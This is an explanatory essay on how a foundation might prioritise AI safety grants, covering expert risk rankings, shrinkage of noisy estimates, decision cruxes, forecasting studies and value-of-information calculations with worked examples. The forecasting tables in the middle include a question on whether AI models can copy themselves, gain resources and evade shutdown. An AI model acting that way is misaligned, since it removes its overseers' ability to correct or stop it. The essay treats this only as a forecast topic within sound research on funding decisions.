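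Auditing is the only project that scores in the top ten on both measures, which is encouraging for the foundation's plan to start an auditing organisation. But the researchers rearranged the two published lists to avoid overlap, and left auditing off the list of the ten most cost-effective projects. A funder who looked only at the cost-effectiveness list would miss the project with the second-highest score.

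Irregular also sells audits to AI companies, and its staff helped design the scoring. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The result still has some value because the workshop participants supplied the importance ratings, but the foundation should get a second opinion from people with no financial stake in the result.

### A ranking of dangers

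*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 risks from AI rather than ways to reduce them. The study surveyed 272 experts from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes extra precautions:

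| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five are nearly tied on average severity. Dangerous capabilities score well over 1.5 times as high as false information on the chance of catastrophe, although the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

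The averages hide such differences because each level covers a very wide range. A risk that is certain to be severe (4) has the same average score as one that is equally likely to be substantial (3) or catastrophic (5). But if substantial means 50 deaths, severe means 10,000 and catastrophic means 2 million, the second risk kills about 100 times as many people on average.

The ranking also depends on the question. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6 to 7 percent, while their estimates for environmental harm and dangerous capabilities were both 12 percent.

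Saeri and colleagues caution against reading a large fall as a sign that a risk is tractable, because some precautions may already be under way, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. They didn't ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work. The foundation can use their results to fill in an importance column, but it needs other sources for the remaining columns. The study does cover concentration of power, for which the 2025 survey has no score.

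### Why the winner is probably overrated

Even if nobody is biased, someone who picks the option with the highest rough estimate should expect it to turn out worse than the estimate, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse*. An option tends to get the highest estimate because it is good or because the errors happened to favour it, and often for both reasons. Similarly, the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid is often the one who underestimated the costs.

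Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a typical error of 1 unit. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With 76 such projects, it will average about 2.4. A longer list of candidates therefore makes the winner's score less believable. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 after correcting an error in their simulations.

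The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the winner may still be fine, and that the mistake is to believe its estimate. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the project with the highest one is still the best bet. The foundation would only have to remember that a project whose estimate is a little above its funding bar may really be below it.

When some estimates are much noisier than others, the highest can be the wrong choice.

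### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before looking at the project. Noisy estimates should move further than precise ones:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes.

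Suppose the foundation thinks grants in this field do 2 units of good per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 2. It estimates 4 units for research on deception, with a typical error of 1, and 8 units for a campaign to require safety testing by law, with a typical error of 6.

| Option | Estimate | Typical error | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on deception | 4 | 1 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
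| Campaign for a testing law | 8 | 6 | 4 ÷ (4 + 36) = 0.1 | 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 |

The campaign looked twice as good as the research, but now it looks worse because the foundation doesn't trust its own guess at the odds. A campaign with a well-established 10 percent chance of success would need little adjustment, even though it would probably fail.

The reversal depends on the prior. If the true values of grants have a standard deviation of 6 instead of 2, the adjusted estimate is 5 for the campaign and about 3.9 for the research, so the campaign ranks higher. The two estimates are equal at a standard deviation of about 4.

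A funder can get some idea of the right figure from its own records. If two staff members estimate the same grants separately, their disagreements give a rough measure of the errors. Past estimates vary both because grants differ and because of errors, so subtracting the variance of the errors leaves the variance of the true values. If past estimates have a variance of 10 and the errors a variance of 6, the true values have a variance of about 4, as in the example. This method misses mistakes that all the staff share, so it usually shrinks estimates too little.

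*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, from 2016, contains a real example of this kind of reversal. Its first estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times as high as its estimate for animal advocacy. But the AI estimate was much less certain, and after adjusting for this uncertainty, the model rated animal advocacy about twice as good. The author had expected AI safety to score higher. Both figures are now out of date, and the model was fragile. An arithmetic error had put a third option far ahead of both causes, and correcting it moved that option slightly below AI safety.

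The 2016 model shrinks the logarithms of its estimates, which makes sense in this field because errors are more often multiples than fixed amounts. The shape of the prior also matters. The author notes that a Pareto prior, which allows for a few enormously valuable projects, shrinks high but uncertain estimates much less. Funders who practise hits-based giving believe in something like that distribution, so they have a reason to shrink high estimates less. But the same belief makes it easy to justify whatever number they like, so they should choose the prior before they see the scores.

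### A specimen table

The foundation could compare its three options in a table like the one below. All the figures are invented, and each row assumes a $3 million grant over two years. The auditing estimate of 1.7 units per $1 million comes from the earlier calculation, with a typical error of 2.

The bottleneck and dependency columns use words because a score such as "2 out of 5 for staffing" wouldn't show that the auditors and the researchers might be the same people. Some rows also depend on each other. The campaign and the auditors are complements, so the foundation should estimate the value of funding them together before it rejects either.

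| Pathway | Good per $1M: estimate → adjusted | Bottleneck | Dependency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on deception | 4 → 3.6 | Senior researchers to supervise the work | AI companies have to use the tests | Typical error of 1; can the team find a supervisor? |
| Campaign for a testing law | 8 → 2.6 | Staff with political experience | Needs reliable tests and enough auditors | Typical error of 6; how likely are success and a backlash? |
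| Auditing organisation | 1.7 → 1.8 | Experienced auditors | Needs the full $3M to start; worth more if the law passes | Typical error of 2; will any company let the auditors in? |

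## Finding the questions on which a choice turns

The foundation's table ends with a column of open questions, such as whether the research team can find a supervisor and whether any company will give the auditors access. The foundation can't investigate them all, so it needs to know which answers could change where its $3 million goes.

People who work on AI safety use the word *crux* for two kinds of question. The answer to a belief crux would change what someone thinks, while the answer to a decision crux would change what a funder does.

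If new evidence halved the foundation's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from 20 percent to 10, each of the three projects in the table would be worth half as much, because they all do good by lowering that risk. The research would be worth 1.8 units per $1 million, the campaign 1.3 and the auditors 0.9, so the research would still rank first. The size of the risk is a belief crux, and it could be a decision crux for someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, but it doesn't help the foundation choose among these three projects.

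A question can also matter to a funding choice without being evidence about the fate of humanity. For example, a particular senior researcher's decision on supervising the deception team may determine whether the grant is worth making.

### Where the choice flips

To find its decision cruxes, the foundation first states the choice, which is to give $3 million to whichever project does the most good per dollar. It then lists the assumptions behind each project's estimate and asks how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for a different project to rank first.

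Suppose the research's 3.6 units assume a 90 percent chance of finding a supervisor, and that the grant is worth 4 units with a supervisor and nothing without one. The campaign is the runner-up at 2.6 units. The two are equal when

4 × chance of a supervisor = 2.6

so the choice flips if the chance falls below 65 percent. The table below repeats this for the other assumptions, again with invented numbers. It treats the campaign as a 10 percent chance of a law worth 30 units, minus a 5 percent chance of a backlash that costs 8.

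| Assumption | Best guess | The choice flips | Where an inquiry could move the guess | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research team finds a supervisor | 90% | below 65% | near 0% or 100%, once someone says no or yes | yes |
| AI companies use the team's tests | 60% | below 43% | 50% to 70% | no |
| The campaign wins its law | 10% | above 13% | 5% to 20% | yes |
| The campaign causes a backlash | 5% | never | 0% to 10% | no |
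| A company lets the auditors in | 40% | above 80% | near 0% or 100%, once a company refuses or signs | yes |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 20% | never | 1% to 30% | no |

The fourth column shows where the foundation's guess could end up after it investigates. A signed agreement would raise the chance of access from 40 percent to nearly 100, well past 80, and make the auditors worth about 4.5 units, more than the research. Nothing could settle the campaign's chances as clearly before the vote, though a count of the legislators who have promised their support would help.

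With these numbers, the campaign would lose to the research even if it carried no risk of a backlash, so a cautious funder could spend weeks studying that risk alone without changing the choice. But without that risk, the campaign would need only a 12 percent chance of success to match the research. Assumptions that don't affect the choice individually can affect it in combination, so the foundation should also test pairs that are likely to change together.

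### Questions with dates and conditions

"Will the auditors get access?" is still too vague, because a company might offer them an old model and forbid them to publish anything. A better version is "By March 1, 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind sign an agreement that gives the auditors access to an unreleased model and lets them publish their main findings?" Anyone can check the answer, and it will be known before the foundation has to decide.

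Making a question precise enough to settle can change what it measures. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, turned experts' ideas into questions that someone could later settle. One expert suggested the arrival of advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 percent confident such an AI existed. That question is easy to settle, but it partly measures Carlsmith's opinions. The institute's writers therefore looked for ways each question could come out "yes" without the event the expert had in mind, or "no" even though it happened.

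### Asking experts what would change their minds

The institute wanted more informative questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In interviews of about an hour, each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely. The interviewer usually asked first for an event that would happen by 2030, then for later ones.

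Staff turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters screened them, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed. For comparison, they also judged ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

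The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments would respond badly. On average, it provided 6.3 percent of the information that certainty about extinction would provide. The most informative popular question provided 0.28 percent. That question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

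The nine-fold advantage slightly overstates how well the method works. Users of forecasting sites pick questions that interest them, and nobody had chosen the popular ones for what they reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had also passed the first screen, so they were better than the typical interview question. With eight judges, one who learns a lot from a question can dominate its average. McCaslin and colleagues found that, for every question, at least one judge learned little or nothing.

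The screen was also unreliable. It discarded the question that later ranked first, after the researchers had put it back for a follow-up survey. A funder using this method should be slow to discard questions on a one-minute judgement, and should encourage experts to propose more likely, less dramatic events, because the interviewees tended to propose dramatic ones that probably won't happen.

### What the score measures

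The institute calls its score the value of information, or VOI. Let U be the outcome that people ultimately care about, here extinction, and C the crux. P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. Then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new belief q is from an old belief p. It is zero if the belief doesn't change. The formula weights the change after each answer by how likely that answer is, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

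Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of the risk rises to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7 percent. With base-10 logarithms, the two changes score 0.00797 and 0.00266, so

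VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the question offers about 2 percent of the maximum.

This formula doesn't include grants or their results. The score measures how much someone expects to change their mind about extinction, whereas decision analysts use "value of information" to mean the expected gain from making a better choice, which EVPI and EVSI measure. A question can therefore have a high VOI in the institute's sense but no value to a funder who would make the same grant whatever the answer.

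### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

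This disagreement is unusually persistent, though adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their opponents said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said there was no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

The table shows five of the questions participants considered, all of which resolve by 2030. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

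| Question | Chance of "yes": worried, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
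| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Both groups cared much less about whether the other side's authorities would. Learning whether alignment researchers would change their minds would probably drive the groups further apart, because the worried would react to the answer and the sceptics mostly wouldn't.

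The METR question was expected to narrow the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics the most. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to shrink the gap between the middle pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 percent. If METR finds these abilities, that pair's gap would grow to 30 points, because the worried person would become more worried and the sceptic's view would barely change. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which METR doesn't find them and the worried person becomes slightly less worried. Another fairly strong crux was whether the computing needed for top performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month.

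Learning whether the government will require testing would not change the median member's view in either group. But it matters a great deal to the foundation, which is considering a campaign for such a law. If the worried are right that the law has an 80 percent chance, it may well pass without the campaign. If the sceptics are right that the chance is 10 percent, the campaign could make more difference, though it may also be hopeless.

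The METR question shows the same mismatch between belief and choice. On the earlier assumptions about what $1 billion of safety work achieves, AI safety is a better use of money than a health charity that saves a life for $5,000 only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.25 percent. A sceptical funder at 0.12 percent would choose the charity, but would switch if a finding by METR raised its estimate to 1 percent. A worried funder at 20 percent would choose AI safety whatever METR found. Yet the question's median VOI was over 4,000 times as high in the worried group as among the sceptics. As a share of each person's maximum, the scores are much closer, but the worried group's is still higher, at 1.35 percent against 0.90 percent for the sceptics.

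### What has happened since

Nobody seems to have published a tally of which questions have resolved. Most can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. AI has improved so quickly that some of the conditions about coding and mathematics may already be met. But both groups said those questions would hardly affect their views, so early answers may not reduce their disagreement.

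Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions from the interview study, along with the risk of extinction. The debate study also appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI advances that later happened, while domain experts gave 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This is a reason not to rely on superforecasters alone to judge which questions about AI are informative. If they underestimate an event's probability, they will usually give it too low a score. The tournament doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since someone can predict test results well and still misjudge what powerful AI would do.

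### When people divide up the world differently

Both studies drew their questions from a shared list and compared people's answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that this method can miss the real disagreement, because people build their views from different basic concepts. In its example, Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, while Bernice judges a government's competence separately for each kind of crisis. Two questions about two crises are therefore nearly the same question to Arjun but quite different questions to Bernice, and a list of scores wouldn't reveal this.

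The essay suggests that two people each draw their own tree of questions, then assign probabilities to the questions in the other's tree. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or how events are connected. This takes longer than a survey, but two grantmakers who keep disagreeing could do it in an afternoon.

In the debate study, some worried participants said a finding by METR would lower their estimate of the risk, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time. Others said it would raise their estimate, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Taking the median combines these opposite changes into one small change.

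*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, sorts disagreements by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. Questions about what will happen by a given date are best suited to factual disagreements. They won't settle a moral disagreement between two grantmakers, such as how much future generations matter.

Funders should also be careful not to treat these estimates as measures of what an event would cause. Most participants seem to have estimated the risk in a world where the event had happened, including whatever else would probably be true of that world. For example, a government might pass strict AI laws because AI had become frightening. Someone could then expect more danger in worlds with those laws, even if the laws themselves made people safer. A funder who read that estimate as the effect of the laws could reject a good campaign for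 them.

### Whether forecasts have changed any grants

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with little to show for it, while other donors could point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. The forecaster knew of no clear case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, and thought forecasting survived because people in the movement enjoy it.

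The institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said the institute had done commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants and had influenced AI companies' safety policies, but most of the details were confidential. His best public example is a call for proposals in which Coefficient offered to fund better tests of AI abilities. Forecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and the results had shown that progress on those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg says Coefficient told the institute that these results contributed to the call, and Coefficient's public write-up cites the tournament.

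This is some evidence that forecasting research changed what a funder did, but the tournament was only a partial inspiration, and Coefficient might have made the same call without it. The example also doesn't show that the new grants were better than the ones they replaced. One commenter objected that influence isn't the same as benefit. Rosenberg agreed, and said that the institute had mainly shared its evidence with its funders. Another commenter feared that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts roughly agree.

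He also conceded that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped. He thinks it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to trace. The comparison is reasonable, but it sets a low standard, since he admits that most evaluations of think tanks have disappointed him.

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was the main backer of this work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists two grants to the institute totalling $10.08 million over three years. That is about $3.4 million a year, or a third of a percent of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. If forecasts made that AI safety spending half a percent more effective, they would more than pay for themselves. The critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a big number, and has some reason to, because nobody could observe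 an improvement that small.

Coefficient is well placed to produce better evidence. Open Philanthropy says its staff often predict the main outcomes of grants they approve. They could also record what they intend to fund before each commissioned forecast arrives, and later publish how often they changed their minds. If they almost never did, the forecasts would have been belief cruxes at best.

Another explanation is that the forecasts are fine but organisations don't act on them. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* says that funders kept paying for forecasting platforms while people trying to get institutions to use forecasts struggled to get funding. Its author had interest from the Bank of England and from a team that trains 50,000 British officials, but couldn't fund the workshops they wanted. If that is right, a funder should start from a decision someone is about to make.

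One recent project, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, did start from the grants. It took 18 AI safety proposals that were open on July 31, 2026 and considered three donation sizes for each, including zero. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, FutureSearch defined success as an outcome in which a leading AI company or a government AI safety institute documented using the tools in an official evaluation. The project left out proposals that didn't suit this kind of outcome, such as Doom Debates, which aims to raise awareness of AI risk.

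Forecasts like these are much closer to a decision crux than a forecast of extinction is. If a grant would raise the chance of success from 30 to 45 percent, the foundation knows it is paying for a 15-percentage-point increase. It still has to decide how much good would come from a company using the tools.

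## Calculating what information is worth

Once the foundation has found its decision cruxes, it can calculate what resolving them is worth, in the same units as the grants.

### The formula

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now

The funder has to decide whether to investigate before it knows what it will find, so the first term is an average. The funder lists the possible answers, picks the best choice for each, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is.

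If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a plan to halve air pollution from transport, which a government will adopt only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so the government rejects the plan. Learning that the true figure is 450 wouldn't change that decision, but learning that it is 600 would, and the gain would be the 100 strokes prevented beyond the minimum. The estimate has a 95 percent range of about 120 to 800, so more research might be worth paying for, though it would be worth almost nothing if the range were 120 to 480.

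To write the formula more exactly, let V(a, θ) be the value of choosing a when the facts are θ. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is what the funder would gain on average by learning all the facts:

EVPI = E[maxₐ V(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

The first term is the funder's expected result if it learns the facts before choosing, and the second is its expected result if it chooses without them. No study can be worth more than the EVPI, so the funder can reject any study that costs more without looking at its design.

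The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the value of learning one parameter, φ, while everything else stays uncertain:

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E[V(a, θ) | φ]] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

The vertical bar means "given". The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) replaces φ with Z, the result of a particular study, which may be misleading:

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[V(a, θ) | Z]] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

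A study's net benefit is its EVSI minus its cost. A funder comparing a small survey with a large one should pick whichever has the higher net benefit, provided it is above zero.

### Research grants or mentor training

Suppose the foundation will spend its $10 million on either research grants or training new mentors. It thinks there is a 60% chance that money is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is people instead, grants will achieve little because there are too few mentors to supervise the research. The table uses invented numbers to show how many years of research each option would produce.

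| | Money is the bottleneck (0.6) | People are the bottleneck (0.4) | Expected research-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 50 | 10 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 |
| Mentor training | 20 | 40 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28 |

Without further information, the foundation should fund the grants. If it could learn the truth first, it would fund grants when money is the bottleneck and training when people are, and would expect

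0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46

research-years. The EVPI is 46 − 34 = 12. All of this comes from the 40 percent of cases in which the foundation would otherwise have made the wrong choice, and in each of those it gains 40 − 10 = 30.

The choice between the two flips where their expected values are equal. If p is the probability that money is the bottleneck,

50p + 10(1 − p) = 20p + 40(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.5. Any evidence that leaves the foundation above 0.5 also leaves it funding grants.

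### A survey that is right 80 percent of the time

The foundation can't get perfect information, but it can survey research organisations about what stops them from growing. Suppose the survey gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever bottleneck is the real one. The result will be "money" if money is the bottleneck and the survey is right (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), or if people are the bottleneck and the survey is wrong (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). The chance of this result is therefore 0.56. If it occurs, Bayes' rule raises the foundation's probability that money is the bottleneck from 0.6 to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.86.

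The probability of a "people" result is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. After that result, the probability that money is the bottleneck falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.27. This is below 0.5, so the foundation switches to training.

| Survey result | Chance of this result | New probability that money is the bottleneck | Research grants | Mentor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Money" | 0.56 | 0.86 | **44.3** | 22.9 |
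| "People" | 0.44 | 0.27 | 20.9 | **34.5** |

With the survey, the foundation expects

0.56 × 44.3 + 0.44 × 34.5 = 40

research-years, so the EVSI is 40 − 34 = 6, half the value of perfect information. A result of "money" contributes nothing to the 6, because the foundation was going to fund grants anyway.

A less accurate survey is worth less, and below a certain accuracy it is worth nothing. If the survey is right with probability a, and the foundation always follows it, the expected result is 30a + 16. At an accuracy of 60 percent, that equals 34, the expected result without the survey. A survey that is right 55 percent of the time is better than a coin toss, but the foundation should ignore it, because even if the survey found that the bottleneck was people, the probability that it was money would still be above 0.5.

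Research-years also have to be turned into dollars before the foundation can judge a price. If the survey's cost comes out of the $10 million, and the output of both options is proportional to spending, the foundation should pay at most the c (in millions) for which

40 × (1 − c/10) = 34

or $1.5 million. For perfect information the limit is about $2.6 million. At $200,000 the survey would be a bargain, since the remaining $9.8 million would produce 39.2 research-years instead of 34.

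### Learning one thing at a time

Suppose the foundation is also unsure how well mentor training works. If people are the bottleneck, the training produces either 30 or 50 research-years, with equal probability, which still averages 40. If the foundation learned only which figure is right, the expected value of training would become 24 or 32. Both are below the 34 expected from grants, so it would fund grants either way, and the EVPPI is zero. A careful evaluation of the training programme would be a waste of money if its only purpose were to inform this decision.

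That changes if the uncertainty is larger. If the training produces either 0 or 80, its expected value becomes 12 or 44, and the foundation would switch to it at 44. The EVPPI is then half of 44 − 34, which is 5. Learning the bottleneck alone is still worth 12, but learning both is worth 14, not the 17 you get by adding 12 and 5. The foundation therefore shouldn't value its open questions separately and add up the results.

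Real models have dozens of uncertain inputs. Analysts usually draw thousands of random sets of plausible values, calculate the result of each choice for every set, and fit a curve that shows how the results depend on the input they might study. Graves (2023), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Research Prioritization*, applies this method to a government's decision about a programme of in-kind aid. The estimated benefits ranged from about 1.0 to 1.5 per dollar of aid, while the costs stayed close to 1.35. Learning the benefits exactly was worth about 27 times as much as learning the costs exactly, because the uncertainty about the costs was too small to change the decision often.

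### When the foundation can split its money

So far the foundation has had to choose one option for the whole $10 million. Most funders can divide their money, and diminishing returns give them a reason to.

Suppose the output of each option grows with the square root of what the foundation spends on it, so that a quarter of the money buys half the research. If a share x goes to grants, the foundation expects

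34√x + 28√(1 − x)

research-years. The best split is about $6 million for grants and $4 million for training, which gives √(34² + 28²), or 44.0.

With perfect information, the foundation would spend $8.6 million on grants if money is the bottleneck and get √(50² + 20²) = 53.9. If people are the bottleneck, it would spend $9.4 million on training and get √(10² + 40²) = 41.2. The average is

0.6 × 53.9 + 0.4 × 41.2 = 48.8

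so the EVPI is 4.8, down from 12. The EVSI of the 80 percent survey falls from 6 to 1.6, and the most the foundation should pay for it falls from $1.5 million to about $700,000.

Learning is worth less when the foundation has split its money between the options, because some of the money funds the right one whatever the truth is. When the foundation could back only one option, a wrong choice lost 30 research-years. Splitting does make weak evidence slightly useful. A survey that is right 60 percent of the time was worth nothing before, but is now worth about 0.2 research-years, because the foundation can move a little money instead of all of it.

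A large funder that spreads its grants widely should therefore expect less from a study *per dollar of grants* than a small foundation with one big bet, but it may still gain much more in total. If everything in the example scaled up to Coefficient's planned $1 billion, the survey would cost Coefficient the same as it would cost a $10 million foundation that can't split its money, but it would be worth 163 research-years to Coefficient and 6 to the foundation.

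### How GiveWell prices a trial

GiveWell has published more of these calculations than any AI safety funder. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) reports that GiveWell directs around $10 million a year to new randomised trials and uses an estimate of the value of information as one input to those decisions. GiveWell measures charities in multiples of "cash", the good that GiveDirectly does by giving the same money to very poor households. *How does research affect philanthropy?* (Brown) sets out the inputs to such a calculation with example figures.

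| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Cost of the study | $2 million |
| Funding that would move to the programme each year after a good result | $10 million |
| Years of funding | 10 |
| Chance of a good enough result | 30% |
| Value of the programme after a good result | 11 times cash |
| Value of what the money would otherwise fund | 10 times cash |

Later years count for less, so the ten years are worth about 8.1. The value of the study is then

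0.3 × $10 million × (11 − 10) × 8.1 ÷ $2 million ≈ 12 times cash

This beats the 10 times cash that the money would achieve elsewhere, so the study is worth funding. If the chance of a good result were 20 percent, the study would achieve only 8 times cash and wouldn't be worth funding. It would achieve only 6 times cash if a good result raised the programme's value to just 10.5 times cash.

Staff have to guess most of these inputs. In GiveWell's calculation for a $10 million trial of vouchers for water treatment, staff put the chances of a positive and a negative surprise at 15 percent each, and the trial came out 12 times as cost-effective as giving cash. If they had guessed one in three for each, the same spreadsheet would have given about 27 times. They also made rough corrections, taking off 20 percent for the risk that the trial would mislead them and 10 percent for the chance that someone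 else would pay for a similar one, then adding 30 percent for its usefulness to other funders and researchers.

### A trial that moved $120 million

The clearest case of a study changing later grants is the trial of New Incentives, a charity that gives small cash payments to caregivers in northern Nigeria who have their infants vaccinated. In 2019 GiveWell had to decide whether to pay $3.85 million to complete the trial and keep the charity running in the meantime. Its staff thought there was a 50 percent chance that the programme was less than 5 times as good as cash, and only a 5 percent chance that it was about 10 times as good. They were also unsure what GiveWell's other money would achieve, so they valued the trial under four different assumptions about that.

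| Value of GiveWell's other options | Probability | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times cash | 5% | 69 times cash |
| 5 times cash | 25% | 22 times cash |
| 7.5 times cash | 55% | 4 times cash |
| 10 times cash | 15% | 0 |

The average is 11 times cash. The last row is zero because no result the staff considered possible would have beaten the alternatives. Nearly a third of the total value came from the first row, which the staff gave a 5 percent chance of being true.

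The trial covered 167 clinics. According to Brown, the payments raised uptake of the measles vaccine by 14 percentage points and of two others by 16 and 21. The effect on the share of children with all their vaccines was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess. GiveWell then put the programme at about 11 times cash, roughly the outcome to which it had given a 5 percent chance, and has since directed over $120 million to it. Even if that money would otherwise have gone to programmes worth 10 times cash, the trial gained

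$120 million × (11 − 10) ÷ $3.85 million ≈ 31 times cash

before discounting. It is a success that GiveWell chose to present, though, so it says little about the average trial.

The trial also hadn't settled the most important number, the cost per child. In a review of its first large grant after the trial, GiveWell (2025) concluded that the money had done about 25 times as much good as cash, mainly because the cost per child was $18 rather than the $38 it had expected. GiveWell thinks economies of scale, cost-cutting by the charity and a fall in the Nigerian currency explain the difference, but it hasn't investigated closely. It could learn the real cost at scale only by paying for the programme. A calculation made before a study usually leaves out surprises like this because nobody has thought of the question yet.

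GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* points out that bad news can be valuable too. GiveWell put $250,000 into a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor rural workers travel to find seasonal jobs. In earlier trials, the programme had raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points, but the new trial found no effect in 2017 and a rise of 12 points in 2018. The programme's estimated value roughly halved, falling below GiveWell's bar for funding. Brown says GiveWell would probably have given it $5 million a year without the trial.

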